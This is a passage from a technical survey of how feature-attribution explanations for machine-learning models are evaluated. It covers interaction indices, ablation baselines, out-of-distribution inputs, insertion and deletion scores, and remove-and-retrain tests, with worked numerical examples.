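*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for any number of features. It considers networks that predict by summing contributions, each tied to a subset of the features. In a per-feature network, each contribution belongs to one feature, as in an additive explanation. The deletion error for a set of features is the gap between the actual fall in output when the set is removed and the fall predicted from the contributions. The insertion error is the corresponding gap when the set is restored to an empty input. The paper sums these errors over all 2ᵈ subsets of d features.

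They prove a lower bound on the total deletion error for a product of d features, and another on the total insertion error for a sum of two overlapping products, such as ab + bc, the smallest case. They needed the second function because, for a single product, even an uninformative explanation that scores every feature zero has a total insertion error of only 1, since it is wrong only for the full set of features.

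In their proofs, You and colleagues treat the search for the best scores as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem in which any valid solution to a companion problem gives a lower bound. This method produces a bound for each number of features but no rate of growth, so they estimated the rate by solving the problem numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitting curves to the results. On the fitted curves, the exponential part of the deletion error grows by a factor of 1.94 with each added feature, and that of the insertion error by a factor of 1.22. They present both growth rates as conjectures.

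For the single product, a short argument confirms the exponential growth. Averaging a set of scores over all reorderings of the features never raises the total error, so equal scores are as good as any. When d is even, a score of 2/d for each feature is optimal, and the total deletion error is

C(d, d/2) − 1

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the features. The total is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty. But the number of possible removals grows faster still, from 3 to 15 to 1,048,575, so the average error per removal falls from 0.33 to 0.18. The average insertion error falls much more steeply. For the two overlapping products with 18 features, scores of zero throughout give a total of 128, spread over 262,144 subsets. The totals do grow exponentially, but mainly because there are so many subsets to add up.

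You et al. also prove a positive result, which is more useful. A network can reach zero insertion and deletion error on any polynomial if it has one group for each set of features that the polynomial multiplies together. For f = ab, a single group {a, b} with a contribution of 1 is enough. Like the product, the group's contribution disappears when either feature is removed and returns only when both are back. The function a OR b equals a + b − ab, so it needs three groups, {a}, {b} and {a, b}, with contributions of 1, 1 and −1.

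In the theorems by You and colleagues, single scores fail because the polynomials contain interactions between features. The paper attributes the failure to "correlated" features, but the theorems involve no data in which features could be correlated. If a model only adds the effects of two correlated features, per-feature scores have no error. The bounds also don't limit how accurately a per-feature network can predict. Each feature's contribution may depend on the whole input, so the network can predict correctly on every complete input and still be wrong about what happens when features are removed.

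The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but someone still has to find them. The system that You and colleagues built learns to pick groups that each contain 20% of the features, runs an existing network on each group alone, and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. Its error rate on ImageNet photographs was 26.7%, lower than that of all 14 alternatives they tested but higher than the original network's 9.7%. It also had the best insertion and deletion scores on those photographs, but those scores apply to the new, less accurate model, not the original network.

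### An impossibility theorem about a different question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reached a similar-sounding conclusion in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

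The theorem concerns users who want to know how a small change in a feature affects the output. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an applicant who earns $20,000. Two models use income alone, and both give a repayment probability of 0.8 at $50,000 and 0.3 at $20,000. Near $50,000, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in both. A user who infers the direction from that score will therefore be right about one model and wrong about the other. If the user instead guesses "rising" with probability p, the chance of being right is p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, and these add up to 1.

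Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. In the language of hypothesis tests, sensitivity plus specificity can't exceed 1, which is what random guessing achieves. They make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
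- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models with either behaviour nearby and a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It concerns a user's success on the least favourable models in the class, so it doesn't establish how often scores mislead people about networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether the scores could identify which direction to change a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

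Feature interactions can't cause this failure, because the two lending models have only one feature each, as do the models that Bilodeau and colleagues plot to illustrate their proof. The score of 0.5 is exactly right about ablation, since replacing $50,000 with $20,000 lowers the output by 0.5 in both models. The mistake is to use that score to answer a question about small changes. Adding interaction terms to the explanation fixes the product example but would not fix this mistake.

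SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties don't make its scores informative about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model to find out. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

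### Explanations that report joint effects

Two models with three features each show what single scores leave out:

f = 4ab + 2c

g = 2a + 2b + 2c

With everything present, both output 6, and the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 2 in both. Yet removing a lowers f by 4 and g by only 2. The Shapley interaction index separates them by giving a score to each pair of features. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states it as

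φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ f(S, i and j) − f(S and i) − f(S and j) + f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket is the second difference, and the weights give each size of S an equal share. For a and b in the first model, S is either empty or contains c. The second difference is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 in the first case and 6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 4 in the second, so the index is 4. Every other pair in f has an index of 0, as does every pair in g.

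A positive index means two features do more together than separately, and a negative one usually means they overlap. This can be confusing when the features lower the output. Suppose a sentiment model outputs −1 if a review contains "bad", "awful" or both, and 0 otherwise. The index for the two words is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is positive even though both words lower the output. Tsang and colleagues argue that such a number is useful for detecting an interaction but describes its effect on the prediction poorly.

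Their method, Archipelago, therefore handles detection and scoring separately. To detect interactions, it computes the second difference for each pair twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups and scores each group I by its effect on an otherwise empty input:

φ(I) = f(only I present) − f(nothing present)

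"Bad" and "awful" together get −1, as a reader would expect. In the model 4ab + 2c, the detection score is 16 for the pair {a, b} and 0 for the other pairs, so the explanation consists of {a, b} with a score of 4 and {c} with a score of 2.

Merging overlapping groups makes the explanation shorter but can discard information. For ab + bc, Archipelago finds the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} and merges them into {a, b, c}, with a score of 2. Removing a lowers the output by only 1, but a reader can't work that out from the merged group. The two separate pairs, which You and colleagues would use, correctly predict the effect of every removal.

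Even an accurate interaction value can leave out something an applicant would want to know, such as why a feature made no difference. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compares an OR case, where the model needs either of two features and the input has both, with an AND case, where the model needs both and the input has only the first. If each feature's replacement value is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the interaction value is −0.25 in both cases. But the first feature is redundant in the OR case because the second is enough on its own, while in the AND case it has no effect because the second is missing.

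The paper distinguishes the OR and AND cases by also measuring the effect of the remaining features when the feature being scored is absent. On average, they raise the output by 0.25 in the OR case and lower it by 0.25 in the AND case. From three such measurements, the method labels each feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off by another feature) or reversed. In tests on known functions, redundancy and gating could never be distinguished from interaction values alone, but the method labeled each correctly about three quarters of the time. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

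König and colleagues' decomposition, DIP, instead splits a feature's predictive power over a whole dataset into what the feature contributes alone, what it gains from interaction, and what it gains or loses through dependence on other features. In one of their examples, two features, X₁ and X₂, can each be 0 or 1. Each equals 1 in half of the cases, and the two agree in 75% of cases. The target is 8 · (X₁ OR X₂) − 1.

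The target has a variance of 15. Either feature alone explains 9 of this, and both together explain all of it, so dropping X₁ costs 15 − 9 = 6. To split up the 6, DIP fits the best additive model, which here is 4X₁ + 4X₂, and treats what remains as pure interaction. The result is

6 = 9 (alone) − 6 (dependence) + 3 (interaction)

For an additive target of 4X₁ + 4X₂ with the same features, the interaction term is zero and the loss from dropping X₁ is 3. DIP's interaction term is a variance, so it can't be negative. The Shapley interaction index for the same OR, with both features present and a baseline of 0, is −8. The two results don't conflict, because DIP's term measures predictive power over a dataset and the Shapley index describes a single output, but a reader who knows only that both measure "interaction" could easily think they do.

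On a dataset of about 6,500 wines, dropping citric acidity barely affected the prediction of quality. DIP showed that citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, but that other features, mainly volatile acidity, could replace it. Residual sugar mattered mostly in combination with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which largely cancel unless the model has both measurements.

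### How researchers test these explanations, and what they cost

Functions with known interactions provide the most direct test. Tsang and colleagues used four functions of 40 features. Their method, Archipelago, ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four, while the Shapley interaction index was near chance on three. But they chose the functions to suit the two settings that Archipelago checks, so the comparison favours it. The method in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* recovered the interactions exactly when it ran on the known functions. On models fitted to data from such functions, 86–91% of its top-ranked pairs were real interactions, slightly below the 91–95% for established indices.

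Tsang and colleagues also compared group scores with human labels. On film reviews, Archipelago's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of phrases, compared with 0.79 for the next-best method. This is evidence only that the scores are plausible, because a faithful score would differ from people's ratings when the model misinterprets a phrase.

A third approach uses the explanation to predict the model's output on many partly masked inputs, and measures how much of the variation in output the predictions account for. This is also an ablation test, but it samples many subsets of features instead of following one ranking. *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in language models, did significantly better on this measure than LIME and another method that gives one score per feature. A formula with interaction terms has an advantage here, because it can always match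 an additive one by setting those terms to zero. The result shows that the interactions are large enough to matter, but not that people can use them.

The number of terms soon becomes a problem. An image cut into 49 patches has 49 single scores, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) explains that measuring one interaction among k features also takes 2ᵏ combinations of presence and absence, before averaging over the other features. Archipelago checks only pairs in two settings, so the number of model runs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. It assumes that larger mixtures of present and absent features don't interact.

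Feature interactions are becoming easier to compute. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) approximate the model with decision trees, compute the trees' interactions exactly, and then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. They report better accuracy than earlier estimators, including on problems with thousands of features.

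Readability hasn't improved at the same rate. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that about 200 terms are often enough for sentiment classification and image captioning, with little gain from adding more. That is a small fraction of the possible terms, but far more than anyone will read to understand how a model classified one film review. Tsang and colleagues display only the strongest three to five pairs, merged into groups, with a slider that reveals more. You and colleagues cap their explanations at 20 groups and found little improvement in accuracy beyond five. Each cut makes the explanation easier to read but less complete, so a test of the full set of terms doesn't measure the quality of the few that a user sees.

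### When a single score is enough

Defenders of single scores can reply that the product example tests the scores on predictions they weren't meant to make. Sarpong and Commey argue that an additive attribution means something only relative to the choices behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that papers report those choices. The same reasoning applies to f = ab. The leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1 correctly measure how far the output would fall if only that feature were removed, and the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct averages over the two orders of adding the features. Both mislead only when someone uses them to predict the effect of removals they don't describe.

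This is a good reply, and it makes single scores defensible when the user is asking the stated question. Some uses, such as giving reasons in a credit notice, require a ranking of single features. Modelling interactions can also improve single scores. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a formula with interaction terms and then converts it into ordinary Shapley values, which are more accurate than those from a purely additive fit.

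But even when the scores are correctly labelled, a user can't work out from them what would happen if two features changed together. For example, 4ab + 2c and 2a + 2b + 2c both produce scores of 2, 2 and 2. The user at least needs a warning that the scores may not add up.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* computes the second difference between each feature and all the others taken together, which adds one number per feature instead of one per pair. With 0 as the baseline, the numbers for 4ab + 2c are 4 for a, 4 for b and 0 for c, and for 2a + 2b + 2c they are all 0. A reader can see that c acts alone in the first model and that a and b do not. A zero suggests that a feature acts alone but does not prove it. In the model ab − ac, the number for a is 0 because its interactions with b and c cancel when all three features are present. Checking each pair separately would reveal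 them.

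## Does the output change because information was removed or because the input became unnatural?

The lender's model is a short formula, so it gives a sensible answer even when an applicant's income is missing. A trained network may not, because it was trained on real photographs and sentences, and an ablation test runs it on photographs with grey holes and sentences with missing words. Networks can behave oddly on inputs unlike their training data, which are called out-of-distribution inputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. A fall in output after a removal could therefore mean that the model lost information it was using, or that it responded oddly to an unnatural input.

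### The objection and a reply

Hooker and colleagues argued that the output may change because the input became unnatural, and they proposed retraining the model as a remedy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* includes random noise as a control in a comparison of attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and plain gradients. It concludes that the output falls both because the information in the removed pixels is lost and because the test creates isolated pixels.

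Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reply in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that explanation methods also use inputs from outside the training data. Integrated Gradients runs the network on blends of the original image and a baseline, while LIME and SHAP switch features off. Anyone who rejects ablation tests for using unnatural inputs should therefore reject many of the explanations too.

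That demand for consistency is fair, but it doesn't fix the test. If a method and a test both use grey patches, their results may agree about how the network reacts to grey patches but show little about how it handles photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that the objection matters and leave the dispute open.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection is too weak. They argue that for one trained model, the cause of a fall is clear, because the prediction changed when the tester replaced some features. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. They object instead that when inputs never occurred in training, the size of the fall depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.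 People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a language model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, a placeholder the model never saw in this training. Suppose two training runs both give "pleasant" a 0.6 probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 0.3 and the other 0.8. The word then scores +0.3 in the first run and −0.2 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about it.

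However, some effects of chance are not faults. If income and savings always go together in the training data, the starting weights may determine which of them a network uses, and a faithful explanation should identify the one it uses. The complaint applies to how the network responds to the placeholder, because it never had a reason to learn that response.

### No replacement value is neutral

Choosing a different baseline may not solve this, because the replacement value can itself carry meaning for the model. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a hypothetical health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Zero is a common stand-in for "missing", but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. Suppose a patient with high blood sugar has a predicted risk of 0.6, and replacing the reading with zero raises it to 0.95. The ablation result would imply that the high reading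 had been lowering the risk.

The same baseline is also a problem for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by its distance from the baseline. If a patient's blood sugar reading really was zero, it would get a score of zero even though it caused the alarm. With a black baseline, the method gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale, and with any other fixed colour it ignores parts of that colour. Replacing readings with the average fails in a similar way, because a reading that is already average doesn't change.

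Sturmfels and colleagues go through several alternatives for images:

- The image farthest from the original, pixel by pixel, has no blind spot but still contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy hides detail, so it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise will sometimes match the original pixel by chance. Averaging over many draws fixes this, but someone still has to choose the distribution.
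- Random training images are natural in themselves, although a blend of two photographs is not.

Sturmfels and colleagues ran ablation tests on 1,000 correctly classified images. Explanations that used a blurred baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. They wonder whether noise baselines would do better in a test that used noise.

### Eleven baselines and 14,000 explanations

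Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied this dependence on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with 11 baselines. Seven baselines filled the removed pixels with a colour (black, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median, or the image's own mean) or with one of two kinds of noise. The other four shuffled pixels or scrambled the image's frequencies. The ResNet50 experiments covered 14,000 explanations.

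The deletion rankings changed so much with the baseline that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. Deletion was just as unreliable in a second experiment, which used a vision transformer, 9 baselines and 6,000 explanations. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) give an example with three methods in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When they removed the most important regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked best if they filled the gaps from random training images and worst if they used a diffusion model (an image generator). Removing the least important regions first reversed both results.

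Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this may be because the different baselines all share a bias. At each step, they measured how unusual the altered image was by how far the network's internal representation of it was from that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Because insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline, it rewards explanations that return the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. On the vision transformer, even the insertion rankings were somewhat unstable.

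Nor does the problem require a complicated network. Picard and colleagues also analyse a linear model:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In a linear model, replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order ranks features by wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out scoring and the method from *RISE* all produce that order. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the value of xᵢ. This favours methods that report the weights, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For f = x₁ + 3x₂ with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, x₁ ranks first under the zero baseline (0.9 against 0.6) but second by weight (1 against 3).

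The published proof has a sign error. It uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the order with the lowest deletion score is the reverse of the one that plain gradients give. Noise between −1 and 0 would give the stated result. The error doesn't change the main point, which is that the best order depends on the input's values with one baseline but not with the other, even though the model is simple and has no interactions.

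Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information, which they measure by the fall in the network's logits, and keep the image close to the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, and those that removed more information made the images more unnatural. Most of the baselines also carried information of their own, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image made up only of the baseline.

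Their proposed baseline is an image made for the particular network. It solves

minimise over φ: ‖ h( F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

where h is the network up to its second-to-last layer, F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into pixels, r holds the average strength of each frequency in the dataset, and φ holds the phases, which set how the frequencies line up. The search adjusts only φ. It looks for an image with a natural mix of frequencies that leaves the second-to-last layer at zero, so that the final layer has nothing to work with except its built-in constants.

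This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the ten or so others, but Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Even if a whole image produces zero activity, a patch of it may not be neutral when it covers only part of a dog. Nobody knows the correct ranking of explanations for a ResNet50, so a better trade-off is only indirect evidence of more accurate rankings.

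### High scores by a different route

Strange inputs can lower the output for the wrong reason, and on an insertion test they can also raise it. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrated this by building a method that optimises the insertion curve directly. It learns five masks, which replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. The area each mask leaves visible contains the area left visible by the next. The method uses gradients to adjust the masks so that the class score is as high as possible, then ranks the pixels by the average of the five masks.

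On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, the method scored 0.849 on insertion, while the best existing method tested scored 0.566. But its maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion score of 0.207 was worse than that of every other method.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network was still computing its answer in the same way. A convolutional network contains channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Their check has three steps:

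1. Run the network on the original image and switch off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most. Stop when the probability has fallen by half.
2. Repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off throughout.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. They call this ratio ρ.

If the network processes the partly restored images through the same channels as the original, switching those channels off should sharply lower the insertion score. On the ResNet50, the fraction of the score that remained (ρ) was between 0.38 and 0.46 for existing methods, but 0.82 for the optimised masks. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the score for any method, with ρ around 0.995. With the optimised masks, the network evidently reached the same answer by other routes, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway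 rerouting.

They also gave the optimiser a completely black image and a target class. Across six networks, it found masks that produced the requested class for 93–100% of targets. The image held no evidence for any class, so the pattern of the mask must have caused the prediction.

The proposed repair, ClipGrad, sets to zero any part of the optimiser's gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version reduced success on black images to 0.1% for the ResNet50 and lowered ρ to 0.42, but the insertion score also fell, to 0.590. The best existing method scored 0.566, so most of the method's advantage without clipping had come from rerouting.

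This is strong evidence that a high insertion score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. It is weaker evidence about published rankings, because the ordinary methods did not show the same behaviour. Methods that search for a good score, such as *PhaseWin*, are a greater concern, although searching over whole image regions gives an optimiser much less freedom than adjusting individual pixels. The check also has limits. Any partly hidden image changes the network's internal state, and no value of ρ marks where the change becomes unacceptable. On a vision transformer, where the check hides image patches instead of channels, the optimised masks had a ρ of 0.453, slightly lower than two established methods at 0.467 and 0.462. Only the black-image test and the comparison of internal activity revealed the problem there.

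### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Grey patches look unnatural, so some deletion tests fill the gap with something realistic instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple in-painting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts, and more recent work uses diffusion models. In-painting predicts the missing part from what remains, so if the remaining pixels predict the missing ones well, it will put back the information that the test was supposed to remove.

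Suppose a lender's model uses only income, with f = 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half have savings, and 90% have both or neither. For an applicant who has both, the correct explanation ranks income first, and the wrong one ranks savings first.

| What replaces a missing value | Output without income | Deletion score, income first | Deletion score, savings first |
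| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Average over applicants who match on the other feature | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.875 |

The last row shows the result with a perfect in-painter. An applicant with savings probably has steady income too, so the in-painter's replacement value restores most of the output. The correct explanation's advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. If the two features agreed for every applicant, the advantage would disappear, and the test could not distinguish the feature the model uses from the one it ignores. The model has no feature interaction, so this failure comes entirely from feature correlation.

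Picard and colleagues describe the same failure in images. In one example, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it, but the in-painter uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The output hardly changes, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. If the tester removes the dog instead, the in-painter may replace it with snow, which adds evidence for a husky. In a second example, one explanation selected random pixels and the other selected coherent regions, but the diffusion model reconstructed the same content from both, so the two would get nearly the same deletion score.

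Plain baselines don't fully avoid this problem. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a pixel's neighbours reveal a lot about its value however the tester removes it. They tried removing a whole box around the centre of each explanation's highlighted area. All the methods then did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

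In-painting is a legitimate way to measure how much the output depends on information that the rest of the input doesn't contain. For the applicant with savings, it doesn't depend much on that information. But someone who wants to know which feature the model uses needs the first or second row of the table. In-painting also doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. Qiu and colleagues note that a generated image can look plausible to a person and still be out-of-distribution for the network. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem in text when they compared five ways of removing random words. Averaging predictions over words that a language model predicted as likely in the gap often left the classifier's accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the best alternative. Hiding the words from the network's attention or using the mask token worked better.

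Artificial scenes avoid some of these problems. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generate bird images from which they can cleanly remove an entire body part.

### Training the model to expect gaps

One can also add altered inputs to the training data, rather than make them look like it. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding, for every example in a training batch, a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. On text with words removed at random, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the method of removing words almost stopped mattering.

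The explanation scores changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best word selections that random search found scored 55.8 points on comprehensiveness for ordinary models and 31.6 for the models trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach on out-of-distribution inputs, because many word selections push confidence to one extreme in a model that wasn't trained on such inputs.

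This is plausible, but the scores also fall for another reason. A model that has to predict the label from a fraction of the words learns to use whatever clues are left. In the lending example, suppose applicants repay if and only if they have a steady income. A model trained on complete forms can ignore savings, but one trained on forms with gaps should learn to predict 0.9 for an applicant with savings and no recorded income, the same figure that the in-painter produced. Training with gaps makes incomplete inputs familiar to the model, but it also teaches the model to infer missing features from correlated ones.

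Training a new model on inputs with missing words leaves other problems unsolved. The test results now apply to the new model, which is fine for someone who plans to use it but doesn't help someone who needs to understand a model already in service. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that this training eliminates the influence of the random seed. And the training removes words at random, whereas the test removes words selected by an explanation.

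Some models are already trained on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by reconstructing text in which random words have been replaced by a mask. Text with a word replaced by that mask is therefore an ordinary input for the model. The model also has other interpretability constraints, and it scores within about 10% of the average for open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

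Madsen and colleagues consider an attribution faithful only if the model has learned to handle the altered inputs and the scores correctly predict what happens when inputs are altered. Masked training meets the first requirement but doesn't ensure that the scores are correct. Their input scores are leave-one-out scores, which can be zero for two words when either word alone is enough to support the model's output.

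*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses a narrower test. It trains image classifiers on pictures with one patch missing, then removes one patch at a time and checks whether the sizes of the resulting drops in the model's output match the ranking of the attribution scores. Removing only one patch keeps the inputs similar to the training data, but it also means the test can't detect anything that takes two removals to reveal. The paper ranked 23 attribution methods and found that Integrated Gradients can beat both Grad-CAM-style maps and methods based on removing parts of the image. The same method came last in Zhang and McMillan's insertion tests.

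### Correcting the score instead

Two further repairs leave the model and the altered inputs alone and change the arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues weight each output by how natural the altered image is. They train a separate detector that gives the original image a naturalness of 1 and a fully grey one a naturalness of 0, and define

Deletion⁺ = ∫ p(θ) · s(θ) dθ

where θ is the fraction of the image removed, p is the class probability and s is the naturalness. The idea is to discount predictions that the model makes on images it can't handle.

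Because a lower deletion score is better, weighting the probability by naturalness can improve an explanation's score when its deletions quickly make the image unnatural, which the weighting was supposed to discourage. If the probability stays at 0.8 while the naturalness drops to 0.5, the image counts as 0.4, just as if removing an important feature had lowered the probability to 0.4 without making the image unnatural.

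The choice of score can also change which method does better. Qiu and colleagues compared the method from *RISE* with their own version, RISE⁺, which builds its explanations using the same detector as Deletion⁺. On a ResNet50 and the VOC photographs, the original did better on ordinary deletion, scoring 0.187 against 0.212 for RISE⁺ (lower is better). On Deletion⁺, RISE⁺ did better, scoring 0.083 against 0.120. Because the detector helped produce both the RISE⁺ explanations and the Deletion⁺ scores, these results are weak evidence of which method's explanations are more faithful. Training the detector for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors.

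Blücher and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, using the same baseline in both tests. The result, symmetric relevance gain, is the combined score that handles pairwise interactions correctly, and it can also cancel the effect of unnatural inputs. Suppose that removing k features lowers the model's confidence merely because the input looks odd, by an amount that depends only on k. Both curves include every value of k, so these drops cancel exactly in the subtraction.

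The cancellation is incomplete when oddness depends on which features are missing, as it may when one explanation leads to the removal of scattered pixels and another to the removal of a solid block. Oddness also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50s that had been trained differently. One stayed confident about the right class even when uniform patches covered much of the image, apparently because it had learned in training to ignore blank areas. Such a model may still correctly classify an image that looks badly damaged to a person.

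Blücher and colleagues report that the symmetric score ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing regions. Picard and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods with 10 baselines and found that the rankings still depended on the baseline. They suggest that the earlier study lacked baselines that remove a lot of information.

The linear model supports Picard and colleagues on this point. With f = x₁ + 3x₂, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, keeping only x₁ gives 0.9 and keeping only x₂ gives 1.2 if the baseline is zero, so the symmetric score ranks x₂ first. If the baseline is 0.5, the outputs are 2.4 and 1.7, and x₁ comes first. Unnatural inputs play no part in either result, because a linear formula handles every value equally well. The rankings differ because the zero baseline tests what would happen if a feature were absent, while the 0.5 baseline tests what would happen if it were typical.

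A researcher who wants a particular method to win can exploit this freedom. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change its outcome, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one, which makes it harder to hide a choice that favors one method. But a ranking averaged over zero and typical-value baselines doesn't answer either question by itself, so a user who cares about one of them still needs the result for the matching baseline.

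## Does retraining the model make the test reliable?

Hase and colleagues trained one model on text with random gaps. ROAR ("remove and retrain") goes further and trains new models for every explanation method compared, on data that already lack that method's top features. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to deal with out-of-distribution inputs.

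### Remove and retrain

For images, the test has four steps:

1. Train a model, then use the explanation method to score every pixel of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set. Do this five times and average the results.
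4. Compare the accuracy with that for a random ranking of pixels.

Lower accuracy is better, because a good explanation should have removed what the new model needed.

A ResNet50 classified 76.68% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were removed according to a random ranking. Models retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

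Many popular methods then did no better than choosing pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 66.75% for plain gradients, 68.20% for Integrated Gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation, another gradient method. Random removal lowered accuracy more than any of these three. SmoothGrad-Squared, a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them, did far better, lowering accuracy to 11.09%, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients and lowered it to 10.41%.

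### How a correct explanation can fail

Suppose a lender's data has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and either one predicts repayment perfectly. The lender's model uses only x₁, so a correct explanation ranks x₁ first. ROAR removes x₁ and trains a new model, which learns to use x₂ instead. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the test rejects the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues raised this objection.

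With a small change to the example, the wrong explanation scores higher. Suppose half of all applicants repay, x₁ matches the outcome for 90% of applicants and x₂ for 95%, and the model still uses only x₁. This can happen because training doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the most predictive feature.

| Explanation | Feature removed | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy of retrained model |
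| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | x₁ | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong | x₂ | 90% | 90% |

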